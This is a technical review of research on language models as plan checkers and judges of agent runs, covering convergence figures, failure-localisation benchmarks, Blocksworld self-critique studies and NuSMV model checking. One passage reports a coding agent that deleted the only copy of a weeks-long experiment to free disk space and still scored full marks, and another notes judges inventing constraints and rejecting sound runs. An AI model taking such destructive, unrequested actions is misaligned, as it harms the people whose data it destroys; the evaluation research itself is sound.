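According to the paper, 62% of the action sequences converged after one round, 89% after two and 96.5% after three. On the slides, Hariharan and colleagues describe the last figure as the share of plans "fixed" within three rounds. But a sequence counts as converged once the judge returns an empty list of objections, which is the loop's only test for stopping early.

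If a plan for making tea omits filling the kettle and the judge misses the omission, it raises no objection, the loop ends in the first round, and the faulty plan counts as converged. A judge that approved everything would therefore reach 100% convergence in the first round. The 96.5% figure includes results from DeepSeek-R1, which left about a third of the flaws in place. Since DeepSeek-R1 objected least often, its loops may well have been among the quickest to finish.

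The paper gives a mathematical argument for convergence, and that has a gap as well. Let E⁽ᵏ⁾ be the number of errors in the plan after round k. The researchers assume that a round of judging and rewriting doesn't increase the expected number of errors. They infer that for some δ > 0

𝔼[E⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾] ≤ (1 − δ) 𝔼[E⁽ᵏ⁾],

which would mean that every round removes at least a fixed share of the errors that are left. This does not follow. If a plan has three errors that the judge never notices, the count goes 3, 3, 3. That satisfies the assumption, and it satisfies the inequality only if δ is zero. The assumption is also open to doubt, because a planner can introduce new errors while it rewrites, as VerifyLLM did when it poured a cat's milk into a bowl that the robot had never fetched.

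Measuring how often a loop ends on a good plan requires a check other than whether the judge has stopped objecting. When Stechly and colleagues studied models that criticise their own plans, they had a sound validator that could check each final answer. For household plans, the closest equivalent would be to run the revised plan in the simulator, though a simulator covers only what its designers built into it.

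### Locating the mistake in a longer record

The early pick-ups are hard to notice because the relevant steps are far apart, so checks may get worse as plans get longer. Episodes of 14 actions are too short to test this. The best evidence comes from research on software agents, where a *run*, the complete record of what an agent did on one task, can have more than a hundred steps.

This evidence applies only indirectly to checking plans before execution. A judge reading a recorded run sees the result of each action, such as an error message or a failed test, while a judge checking a plan beforehand sees only the plan. The results can reveal a mistake, but they also add a lot of text, which makes small mistakes easier to overlook.

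In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps from three fields: fixing software bugs, working at the command line, and analysing biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. As with the plans that Kumar and Cohen studied, later errors often follow from the first one. In the software runs, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one.

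Six leading models then served as judges, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each read a whole run, with the agent's reasoning, actions and results, and had to give the number of the first wrong step or state that there was none. These are the results on runs that did contain a mistake:

| | Science | Command line | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of steps | 9.5 | 24 | 23 |
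| Exact step named, best judge | 63.2% | 32.3% | 26.8% |
| Exact step named, worst judge | 36.8% | 22.7% | 7.2% |
| Within three steps, best judge | 84.2% | 54.2% | 48.7% |

The best judge identified the exact faulty step in most of the short science runs but in only about a quarter of the long software runs. Many of the wrong answers were close enough to help a person reviewing the run find the right area, but an automatic repair that changes the wrong step may break something that worked.

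Rahman and colleagues attribute the decline to length. The comparison supports this less firmly than they suggest, because the fields differ in much besides the number of steps. The science figure rests on only 38 failed runs, of which the best judge got 24 right. The command-line runs are as long as the software runs, yet all six judges did better on them. The first mistake in a command-line run typically comes around the seventh step, compared with the fourteenth in a software run, which may make it easier to spot. Length also lowers the odds of being right by chance, since a blind guess will hit the right step about once in 10 tries in a typical science run and once in 23 in a typical software run. Rahman and colleagues write that the decline also appears within each field, but the paper has a placeholder where the figure for this should be.

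### Noticing that something went wrong

The judges' best F1 scores for detecting whether a run contained a mistake were 80% for science, 88% for the command line and 70% for software. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it.

These scores make the judges look better than they are, because F1 depends on the share of runs that failed. Three quarters of the command-line runs failed, so a judge that flagged every run would get an F1 of 86%. The same strategy would score 68% on software and 54% on science. The judges clearly beat this baseline only on science.

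One can work out from the reported figures how often GPT-5.5, the judge with the highest F1 on software and on science, raised a false alarm:

| | Science | Software | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that GPT-5.5 flagged | 79% | 82% | 98% |
| Sound runs that GPT-5.5 flagged | 11% | 55% | about 80% |

On command-line tasks, it caught nearly every failure but also rejected about four out of five sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient on software tasks, where it flagged 32% of the failed runs and 17% of the sound ones. Both strict and lenient judges can therefore be poor at distinguishing failed runs from sound ones.

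As a remedy, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes comparing how often a judge flags faulty runs with how often it flags clean ones. Its experiment inserted a single fault into correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. Some types of fault left the customer's request and the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It can't have detected the faults, because it read the same text as in the clean runs, which it flagged just as often.

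When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It did noticeably worse when it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, so the instruction to check the steps matters. The judge in the TEACh study had a similar instruction. Faults that an experimenter inserts into scripted runs are probably easier to find than agents' own mistakes, so the perfect score may not carry over to those.

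### Harmful steps that count as correct

One of the runs that Rahman and colleagues describe resembles the upside-down cup example. An agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. It then finished the project and received full marks. Most people would take for granted that you look inside a directory before deleting it.

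In an audit of the larger collection of 2,518 runs, a language model identified 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A second model gave a different count, so the total is uncertain. Human labelers had marked 54% of the 65 actions as correct because a step counted as a mistake only if it led away from a solution, and an agent can delete somebody's experiment and still finish its project. A judge that agreed with every label would therefore have passed more than half of the unsafe actions.

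### A second set of labelled runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks judges to label every step instead of only finding the first mistake. Its 1,000 runs contain 8,509 steps by agents that answer research questions, call software tools or deal with customers. Each step is correct, neutral or incorrect. Neutral steps are reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening a web page that turns out to be missing. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake.

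Of the 20 models tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering did best. It labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but was right about the first error in only 65.8% of the runs. The rule about dependent steps helps explain the difference. If an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 10 and never recovers, a judge that first notices the problem at step 6 labels eight of the ten steps correctly but still gets the first error wrong.

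The 65.8% is not comparable with the percentages from TRAVERSE, the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, because Fan and colleagues included runs without errors, and a judge earns credit for these by reporting no errors. The 81.6% is better than it may look, because two trained people who labelled the same steps agreed on only 89.1% of them.

The best commercial judge and the best freely available one both tended to call steps correct, so false acceptances were a particular problem. They overlooked small factual errors in long passages and missed cases where an agent repeated a failed action unchanged. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges usually mistook them for correct ones. The judges also wrongly rejected some steps, sometimes because they read too much into a rule or made up a constraint that the task did not have. A common-sense check is especially prone to making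 up constraints, because it is meant to apply requirements that nobody wrote down.

On the longest quarter of the runs from each source, accuracy on single steps was 4 to 13 points lower, depending on the model, and accuracy on the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. This comparison is better evidence about length than a comparison between fields, because the long and short runs come from the same kinds of task. It still isn't conclusive, because unsuccessful runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four sources. The longest quarter therefore probably had fewer runs without errors, and those are the runs on which a judge that leans towards "correct" scores easily.

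### How much of the difficulty comes from length

Other studies from 2026 report similar results. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method for tracing an agent's failure through the dependencies between its steps. Within a single benchmark, the method found the exact step in 45.8% of the runs with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. It did better than the competing methods in both groups.

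*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had judges choose the better of two runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. In long runs, they often failed to penalise a safety violation at the very end if everything before it had gone well. Such a judge might approve a household robot's plan because the first thirty steps are sensible, even though the last one leaves the gas on.

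Training can partly correct this weakness. Rahman and colleagues trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on labelled runs from software and command-line work, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the far larger judges. When it chose among several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by a leading agent. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their runs, which raised its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from what general-purpose models were trained on, not from the length of the records.

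*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives more direct evidence on checking a plan before it is carried out. Its models received only an initial state, a plan and a goal, and had to classify the plan as valid or invalid. The researchers trained small models of an older design for this one task, using plans of 11 to 100 actions, and tested them on plans of 101 to 200.

The models remained highly accurate on the longer plans in some test domains but became less accurate in others, much as the paper's theory had predicted. For example, they had little trouble with a domain in which no action ever makes a fact false. There, a checker only has to know whether some earlier step established what the current step needs. When actions can undo each other's effects, it has to know which of them came last, as when someone fills, empties and refills a kettle. What a checker must keep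 track of can therefore matter as much as the number of steps. These experiments test validity under a written model of the world, so they don't show how length affects a language model's ability to notice a requirement that the written model omits.

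## Block-stacking plans and the dispute over self-checking

People supplied the correct answers for the recorded tasks, and they sometimes disagreed. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks on a table, the rules are fully specified, so the program VAL can determine with certainty whether any plan is correct. Researchers can also generate as many new problems as they like. Blocksworld therefore became the main testing ground in a dispute that began in 2023 over whether a language model can find the mistakes in its own plans.

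The block-stacking puzzle tests whether a model keeps track of what each action changes, which is more basic than noticing unstated requirements. The puzzle has no such requirements, so a model could check block plans perfectly and still miss an upside-down cup in another kind of plan. A second version states the same rules in different words, which shows how much the model relies on knowing what blocks are.

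### One puzzle in two vocabularies

In Blocksworld a hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the four actions and gives them unrelated names:

| Action | Name in Mystery Blocksworld | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | Attack X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty |
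| Put down X | Succumb X | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X |
| Stack X on Y | Overcome X from Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| Unstack X from Y | Feast X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

The facts get new names too. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "hand empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on" becomes "craves". A conventional planning program treats all names as arbitrary labels, so the change doesn't affect it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, produced correct plans for 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems but only 4.3% of the disguised ones.

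One example of a flawed plan starts with a red, a blue and a yellow block side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow.

| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | yes | the hand holds red |
| Stack red on blue | yes | red is on blue, so blue is no longer clear |
| Pick up blue | no, blue isn't clear | undefined |
| Stack blue on yellow | not checked | |

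The plan stacks the right pairs in the wrong order. It would work if the hand put blue on yellow first and then red on blue.

With real blocks, a person could lift the blue block with the red one still on top of it and the plan would succeed, but the written rules forbid this. Familiarity with blocks helps a checker picture the tower, but it can also lead the checker to pass a step that breaks a rule. In the Mystery version, there is no tower to picture, so the checker has to follow the rules as written. The third step, "attack object b", fails because "overcome" has made "province object b" false.

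### Should checking be easier than planning?

The classical argument that checking a plan should be easier than making one comes from the theory of computation. A planner may have to search through many arrangements of the blocks, and five blocks can stand on a table in 501 different arrangements and seven blocks in 37,633. A checker only follows the one plan it has, looking up two or three facts per step. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who has a checker can build a planner by proposing candidate plans and testing each one, so the difference between the two tasks is the computation needed for the search.

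If this holds for language models, a model that writes poor plans could still recognise them as poor and try again until it gets one right. Many self-correction methods depend on this, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes as their implicit assumption. The paper also mentions research on tasks where models generate better than they check.

Stechly and colleagues reply that the theory measures the work a procedure takes, and a language model may not be carrying out the procedure. They think these models do something closer to approximate retrieval, producing answers that resemble those to similar questions in their training text. If so, the fact that checking takes few steps should make little difference, and an unfamiliar plan could be as hard to judge as an unfamiliar problem is to solve.

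Another objection doesn't depend on how language models work. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating an answer becomes easier as the number of correct answers grows, because any one of them will do, whereas a checker must separate all the correct answers from all the incorrect ones. Every solvable Blocksworld problem has an unlimited number of valid plans, since the hand can always pick up a block and put it down again. Putting all the blocks on the table and then building each tower from the bottom solves every problem whose goal is a set of complete towers. A planner that used only this method would never fail on these problems and would never have to interpret an unusual plan, but a checker has to follow whatever plan it is given.

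Raw percentages can't show whether a model is better at writing plans or at judging them. A coin flip answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, while a random sequence of moves almost never builds the right tower. A model that writes valid plans 40% of the time and judges plans correctly 60% of the time may therefore be better at writing them. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection are more informative.

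### GPT-4 as its own checker

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write and check plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 judged each plan in a separate query and wrote a new one if it rejected the plan. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. VAL then checked the final plans.

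VAL found 55 of the plans valid and 45 invalid. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the valid plans, but also 38 of the invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 84%. GPT-4 solved 40 of the problems without any checking, 55 with self-checking, and 88 with VAL in place of the self-check. The researchers note that part of the improvement from self-checking may come from having several attempts.

In the 2024 study, Stechly and colleagues tested the checker separately by having GPT-4 check 500 plans for each version of the puzzle. A fifth of the plans were correct, a fifth contained an impossible action, a fifth could be carried out but missed the goal, a fifth were random, and GPT-4 had written the rest.

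| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 64 of 345 (18.55%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |
| False rejections | 24 of 155 (15.48%) | 100 of 103 (97.09%) |

With the disguised words, GPT-4 rejected nearly every plan, good or bad. Its accuracy was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting all 500. The self-checking loop reduced the share of these problems GPT-4 solved from 4% at the first attempt to zero, because it rejected its few good plans and then ran out of rounds.

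The Blocksworld figures are approximate, because the study's breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances instead of 64. In that breakdown, GPT-4 rejected every random plan and nearly all the plans that missed the goal, but accepted 30 of the 100 with an impossible action. It did worst on flawed plans it had written itself, accepting 17 of 45 (38%). A checker would be given plans like these in practice, so an average that includes random plans overstates how well GPT-4 would catch errors.

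### How the loop affects the error rate

The 84% from 2023 seems to conflict with these later figures because the two studies counted different things. In the 2023 loop, a rejected plan went back for rewriting, and only the final plan counted. The statistics therefore left out flawed plans that GPT-4 caught in earlier rounds, and GPT-4 had just approved 92 of the 100 final plans.

The loops lasted 3.48 rounds on average, so GPT-4 judged about 348 plans and rejected about 248 of them before the final round. If all the rejected plans were flawed, it wrongly accepted 38 of 293 flawed plans, or 13%. If they were all good, the rate stays at 84%. The true rate is probably close to 13%, because the 2024 test suggests that GPT-4 rejected few good Blocksworld plans.

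The 38% may also be too high. Of the 100 model-written plans in the 2024 test, 55 were valid and 45 invalid, the same split as in the final plans of 2023. If they are the same plans, GPT-4 had already accepted most of the invalid ones once.

As a description of GPT-4 reading a single plan, then, the 84% is inflated. But someone who relies on the loop sees only the plans that come out of it, and 38 of the 92 approved plans were flawed, about two in five. Stopping at the first approval gives flawed plans many chances to get through. Suppose a checker passes 18.55% of flawed plans, and the planner produces nothing else. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 15 plans is

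1 − (1 − 0.1855)¹⁵ ≈ 95%.

A checker that seems tolerable on single plans can therefore be very unreliable as the stopping rule of a loop.

Stechly and colleagues give an example of a loop that ended this way. The orange block starts on yellow, which is on red, with blue beside them. The goal is a tower of yellow, blue, red and orange, from top to bottom.

1. GPT-4's first plan fails when the hand tries to pick up red, because blue is on top of it. GPT-4 rejects the plan, but for a reason it made up, that blue is on top of yellow.
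2. The second plan tries to stack orange on red, although blue is already there. GPT-4 rejects it and gives the correct reason.
3. The third plan breaks no rules but builds the tower in the wrong order: yellow, orange, blue, red. GPT-4 approves it, and the loop ends.

GPT-4 often reached the correct verdict for incorrect reasons. It rejected 25 of the 40 model-written plans that contained an impossible action, but it never correctly identified both the action and the precondition it violated, so a planner that follows its advice will repair the wrong thing.

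The researchers also tried dropping the critique and asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, using VAL to pick out a valid plan. This solved 68% of the problems, compared with 55% for self-checking. They concluded that the content of a critique matters little as long as the verdict is sound. Their Blocksworld results fit this conclusion poorly, since GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when VAL reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when VAL also identified the first error.

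### Google DeepMind's step-by-step check

In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using models from October 2024. They ran a similar loop with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the share of valid plans rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and the majority decided, about two points below the 91.5% reached with VAL, a sound validator, as the checker.

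The main difference was in the instructions, which gave the model the puzzle's formal rules and told it to find each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. VAL follows essentially the same steps, but a language model can make mistakes in them.

To find out which instructions mattered, the researchers removed them one by one, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Each row below also omits the instructions removed in the rows above it.

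| Checking prompt | Valid first plans | Valid final plans | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Without the three-part procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Without the instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

Self-checking added almost 24 points with the full instructions but only 1.4 with the weakest prompt, even though that prompt still asked the model to reason before answering. This seems to be because the model mostly approved plans early with the weakest prompt, although 44% of the first plans were flawed. Each round takes two calls, one to write the plan and one to check it, so the number of calls implies an average of 1.7 rounds with the weakest prompt and about three with the full instructions.

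These results also weaken the objection that self-checking helps only by allowing more attempts. All four versions were allowed the same number of attempts, but a version uses the extra ones only if its checker detects flaws.

Stechly and colleagues had also tried step-by-step reasoning. It lowered GPT-4's false acceptance rate from 18.55% to 7.6% but raised its false rejection rate from 15.48% to 23.9%, and the loop solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%. They prompted the model for intermediate reasoning but didn't require it to write out the state after each action.

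Bohnet and colleagues tested these older prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which allows a fairer comparison than using different models. With problems in plain English and a fixed answer format, self-checking raised the success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.7%, and when the problems were also written in PDDL, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The same model could therefore be a nearly useless checker or a fairly good one, depending on the prompt and format. These differences explain much of the disagreement between the two groups, though the DeepMind team also gave its planner 16 solved examples and used a newer model.

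The results fit both sides of the theoretical argument. Checking is easy for a checker that goes through the plan action by action, as the classical argument assumes. But when Gemini was not told to work this way, it mostly gave an overall impression of the plan, which is close to what Stechly and colleagues feared.

### The mistakes that remained

Most of the remaining errors were false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. On a separate test set with up to seven blocks, self-checking reached 79.5% and VAL 92.7%. The gap is wider than with three to five blocks, perhaps because longer plans give the checker more chances to make a mistake.

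A printed example shows how Gemini can lose track of the blocks when it checks its own plans. Its first plan for a five-block problem tried to pick up a block at the ninth step while another block was on top of it. A later plan used "pick up" for a block that stood on another block, where the rules require "unstack", although the two actions are the same in everyday speech. The check caught both errors. When Gemini checked the final plan, however, it listed one block as both clear and not clear from the sixth step on. The contradiction did no harm, and the final plan was valid, but in another plan the next action might have depended on whether that block was clear.

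Repeated readings reduce such slips. In the experiments on the 1,000 problems, taking the majority of five readings raised the final success rate from 79.7% to 84.6% but more than doubled the number of calls. Two readings did about as well, at 84.5%, because a tie counted as a rejection, so both had to approve. Requiring unanimity makes sense when the checker's typical mistake is to approve too much.

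The method also worked on other planning puzzles. In a delivery puzzle with trucks and planes, the success rate rose from 60.7% to 93.2%, close to the 95.0% achieved with VAL. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while Gemma 2, a much smaller model, didn't improve. A model apparently needs a certain level of ability to follow the procedure reliably.

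### Plan validation by models of 2026

More recently, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested freely available models on questions about 13 planning domains, including 130 on validating plans. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, answered 93.1% of the validation questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% when it could also use a memory of earlier attempts. Accuracy on these questions generally improved with larger models and longer reasoning.

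The same model correctly answered only 39.2% of the questions about which actions are possible in a given state, and 6.9% of those about which actions could ever become possible. These questions require it to consider many possibilities instead of following one plan. The contrast supports the classical argument, at least for models that reason at length. The researchers didn't test the largest commercial models, which may well do better on both kinds of question.

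A model can give a wrong verdict even when it has the information needed for a correct one. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. Averaged over several sizes of Qwen3.5 and over different tasks, the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50% of the time. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) similarly reports that the internal activity of models with extra training in planning can distinguish valid from invalid actions even when the probabilities they assign to those actions do not. Better prompts may work partly by helping models use such information in their answers.

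Other studies from 2026 are less encouraging about self-checking as an add-on. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six ways of prompting and three agent designs, some with self-refinement or a separate critic, and found no clear gain from these additions, though with only 50 tasks they could have missed a modest one. The systems also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks, so they would usually keep trying rather than report that no valid plan exists. On the small grid that Kumar and Cohen used, five rounds of self-refinement produced 51% valid routes by their definition, fewer than a majority vote without critique. When they instead used a simulator to find first errors in 60 practice problems and added the corrections to the prompt, the share of valid routes rose to 89%.

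A model's verdicts can also change when it judges the same plans again. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini compare the same sets of plans with reference solutions three times. For plans that GPT-5.4 had written without help, the measured success rate varied by 6.8 points on average and by 12 points in the worst case, so an improvement of a few points means little if a language model did the scoring.

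### What disguised words reveal

Changing the names does not change the rules, the valid plans or the number of steps. A model that judged plans only by the written rules would therefore give the same verdicts. GPT-4's false rejections rose from 15.48% to 97.09%, so its verdicts on ordinary block plans must have depended heavily on the familiar words.

The loss of familiar meaning seems to have mattered more than the misleading associations of words like "attack" and "pain". When Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues replaced those words with random names, which have no such associations, GPT-4 solved only 2% of the problems, down from 4.3%.

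The dependence is a matter of degree. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the facts of Blocksworld a few at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with the ordinary names and 40.0% once every fact had been renamed. It never refused to answer but produced more malformed and impossible actions, so a user would get no warning that its plans had become less reliable.

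Explicit instructions can partly compensate for this when a model checks plans. GPT-4's false rejections in Mystery Blocksworld fell to 72.8% when it reasoned step by step. With the DeepMind procedure, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on the disguised problems rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, compared with 37.3% when VAL did the checking. The model's inability to write many valid plans in that vocabulary, rather than the self-check, now limited the loop.

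Some newer models seem to rely little on familiar words, at least for planning. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help, and did equally well on a delivery puzzle with ordinary names (96.8%) and a disguised one (97.5%). GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of the Mystery problems, 49.3% of the ordinary delivery problems and 7.3% of the disguised ones. GPT-5-mini scored the answers somewhat inconsistently, but these gaps are far larger than that inconsistency. A recent model may therefore still fail to follow the rules when the names are unfamiliar.

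A common-sense check has to rely partly on what words mean. A model can flag an upside-down cup as likely to spoil the tea only by using what it has learned about what cups are for, and it can't do that if the cup is called "object b" and its orientation "province". But the familiar wording of a plan also makes a broken rule easy to overlook. Users can test for this by renaming the objects and actions and asking the model again about the written rules alone, since a verdict based on those rules would not change.

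## Direct judgement compared with model checking

A language model can judge a plan directly, or it can translate the plan into a formal model for a model checker to judge. In October 2025, Ramani and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group tried both methods on the same kind of plans and found direct judgement more accurate. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 99.59% of the plans when it judged them itself and on 95.89% when a model checker judged its translations. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 80.37% and 52.06%.

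Model checking did not outperform direct judgement, and most of its errors must have come from the translation, because a model checker correctly records where each block is. Gemini made mistakes about block positions when it checked its own plans.

### A two-step plan as a formal model

The formal model in this study is a *Kripke structure*, written K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states, and S₀ contains the states in which a run can start. R lists the states that can follow each state, and L labels each state with the facts that are true in it.

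To build this structure, the language model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable, sets the starting values, and writes each action as a rule that changes some variables if the action's preconditions hold. It then adds a variable called *stage*, which keeps the actions in order. Without it, any action whose preconditions held could come next, and the checker would examine every possible sequence of actions instead of the proposed plan.

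Suppose a red and a blue block stand side by side on a table, and the goal is to have red on blue. The plan is to pick up red and stack it on blue. A correct translation has three reachable states:

| Stage | Facts that are true | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | red on table, red clear, blue on table, blue clear, hand empty | pick up red |
| s1 | holding red, blue on table, blue clear | stack red on blue |
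| s2 | red on blue, red clear, blue on table, hand empty | none |

Every state in a Kripke structure needs a successor, so the last one leads back to itself. In the input language of NuSMV, the model checker that Ramani and colleagues used, the rules for the single fact "holding red" could look like this:

```
init(holding_red) := FALSE;
next(holding_red) := case
  stage = s0 & red_clear & red_on_table & hand_empty : TRUE;
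  stage = s1 & holding_red & blue_clear : FALSE;
  TRUE : holding_red;
esac;
```

NuSMV applies the first line whose condition is met, and the last line leaves the fact unchanged. Each of the other facts needs a similar block. Stacking changes five facts, so in this style the translator has to write its preconditions correctly in five places.

### The search for a counterexample

The goal becomes the formula F(red_on_blue), which means that red is on blue at some point. The checker looks for a *counterexample*, a run on which the formula is false. In the variant that Ramani and colleagues describe, *bounded model checking*, it considers runs of one length at a time. For runs of k steps, it builds one long logical formula:

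ψₖ = Init(q₀) ∧ Trans(q₀, q₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(qₖ₋₁, qₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(q₀, …, qₖ)

Here q₀ to qₖ are the states of the run. The formula requires that the run starts in an allowed state, that each state may follow the one before, and that the run breaks the requirement. Another program, a SAT solver, then looks for true and false values that satisfy all of this at once. If it finds them, they spell out a counterexample. (The paper's labels are confusing here, because it records a valid plan as "SAT" and an invalid one as "UNSAT", although a satisfiable ψₖ means that the plan fails. Presumably "SAT" means that the formal model satisfies the goal formula.)

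No finite sequence of steps can prove an "eventually" formula such as F(goal) false, because a run that hasn't reached the goal may still reach it later. The checker has to find a run that enters a loop and never reaches the goal. Searching for such runs is enough, because *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) cites a classic result by Vardi and Wolper that if a finite-state system violates an LTL formula, at least one counterexample is a lasso, a path that ends in a loop.

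In the two-block example, runs of zero or one step contain no loop, so they can't be counterexamples. A run of two steps reaches s2, which repeats forever, but red is on blue there, so this run isn't a counterexample either. If the plan has its steps in the wrong order, the hand can't stack red at s0 because it isn't holding the block. It picks red up at s1 and holds it forever from s2 on. That run is a lasso on which the goal never comes true, so the checker reports it, and a person can see from it where the plan went wrong.

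If a search stops too early, finding no counterexample does not prove that none exists. With a limit of one step, for example, the checker would find no counterexample to either version of the plan. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) uses the term "completeness threshold" for the length at which the search can safely stop. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* reports that this length has been fairly hard to find for LTL formulas in general. It is easy to find for a single fixed plan, because nothing new can happen once the last stage has begun to repeat.

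### Accuracy with and without the model checker

The plans came from a test called *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). Some reach the goal, some can be carried out but miss it, and some contain an impossible action. In the original test, the model must also say what is wrong with a flawed plan, and GPT-4 scored 58.6%. Ramani and colleagues asked only whether each plan was valid, which is easier. About 58% of their plans were valid, so calling every plan valid would have scored about 58%.

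The first two rows of this table are the reported results, and the others follow from the reported figures by arithmetic.

| | GPT-5, direct | GPT-5, model checker | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where there was a verdict | 99.59% | 95.89% | 80.37% | 52.06% |
| Plans without a verdict | 0% | 6.87% | 0% | 34.61% |
| Accuracy if a missing verdict is an error | 99.59% | 89% | 80.37% | 34% |
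| False acceptances, share of flawed plans | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3% | 40% |
| False rejections, share of good plans | 0.4% | 7% | 32% | 54% |

Plans have no verdict when NuSMV could not read their translations, and the reported accuracy leaves them out. The third row is the relevant one for someone who needs a verdict on every plan. A cautious robot might instead reject every plan without a verdict, which would be correct for the flawed ones. If these rejections are counted as verdicts and both methods were given the same plans, accuracy would be about 92% for GPT-5 and 48% for GPT-4o, still well below direct judgement.

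With GPT-5, using the NuSMV model checker instead of direct judgement hardly changed the rate of false acceptances but led to far more good plans being rejected. With GPT-4o, it made both errors more common. GPT-4o accepted only about 3% of the flawed plans when it judged them directly, but the share rose to 40% when NuSMV checked its translations. GPT-4o and NuSMV together scored 52.06%, while calling every plan in that group valid would have scored about 56%.

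The abstract gives a more favourable impression. It reports an F1 score of 96.3% for GPT-5 with the model checker and calls this excellent, but omits that GPT-5 scored 99.65% without it. It also says GPT-5 was "almost always producing syntactically perfect formal representations", although about one translation in 15 was unreadable. The conclusion describes the result as "without significant loss in performance", but the share of errors among plans with a verdict rose tenfold, from 0.41% to 4.11%. All of these figures are in the paper's results table, and the abstract says that writing formal models with the right meaning remains a problem for future work.

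The formal route might have done better with a different setup. GPT-5 ran at "low", the lowest effort setting the paper mentions, and had one worked example and one attempt. Sending NuSMV's error messages back to GPT-5 might have repaired many of the translations that NuSMV could not read, but it would have added time to a check that already took about three times as long as a direct one.

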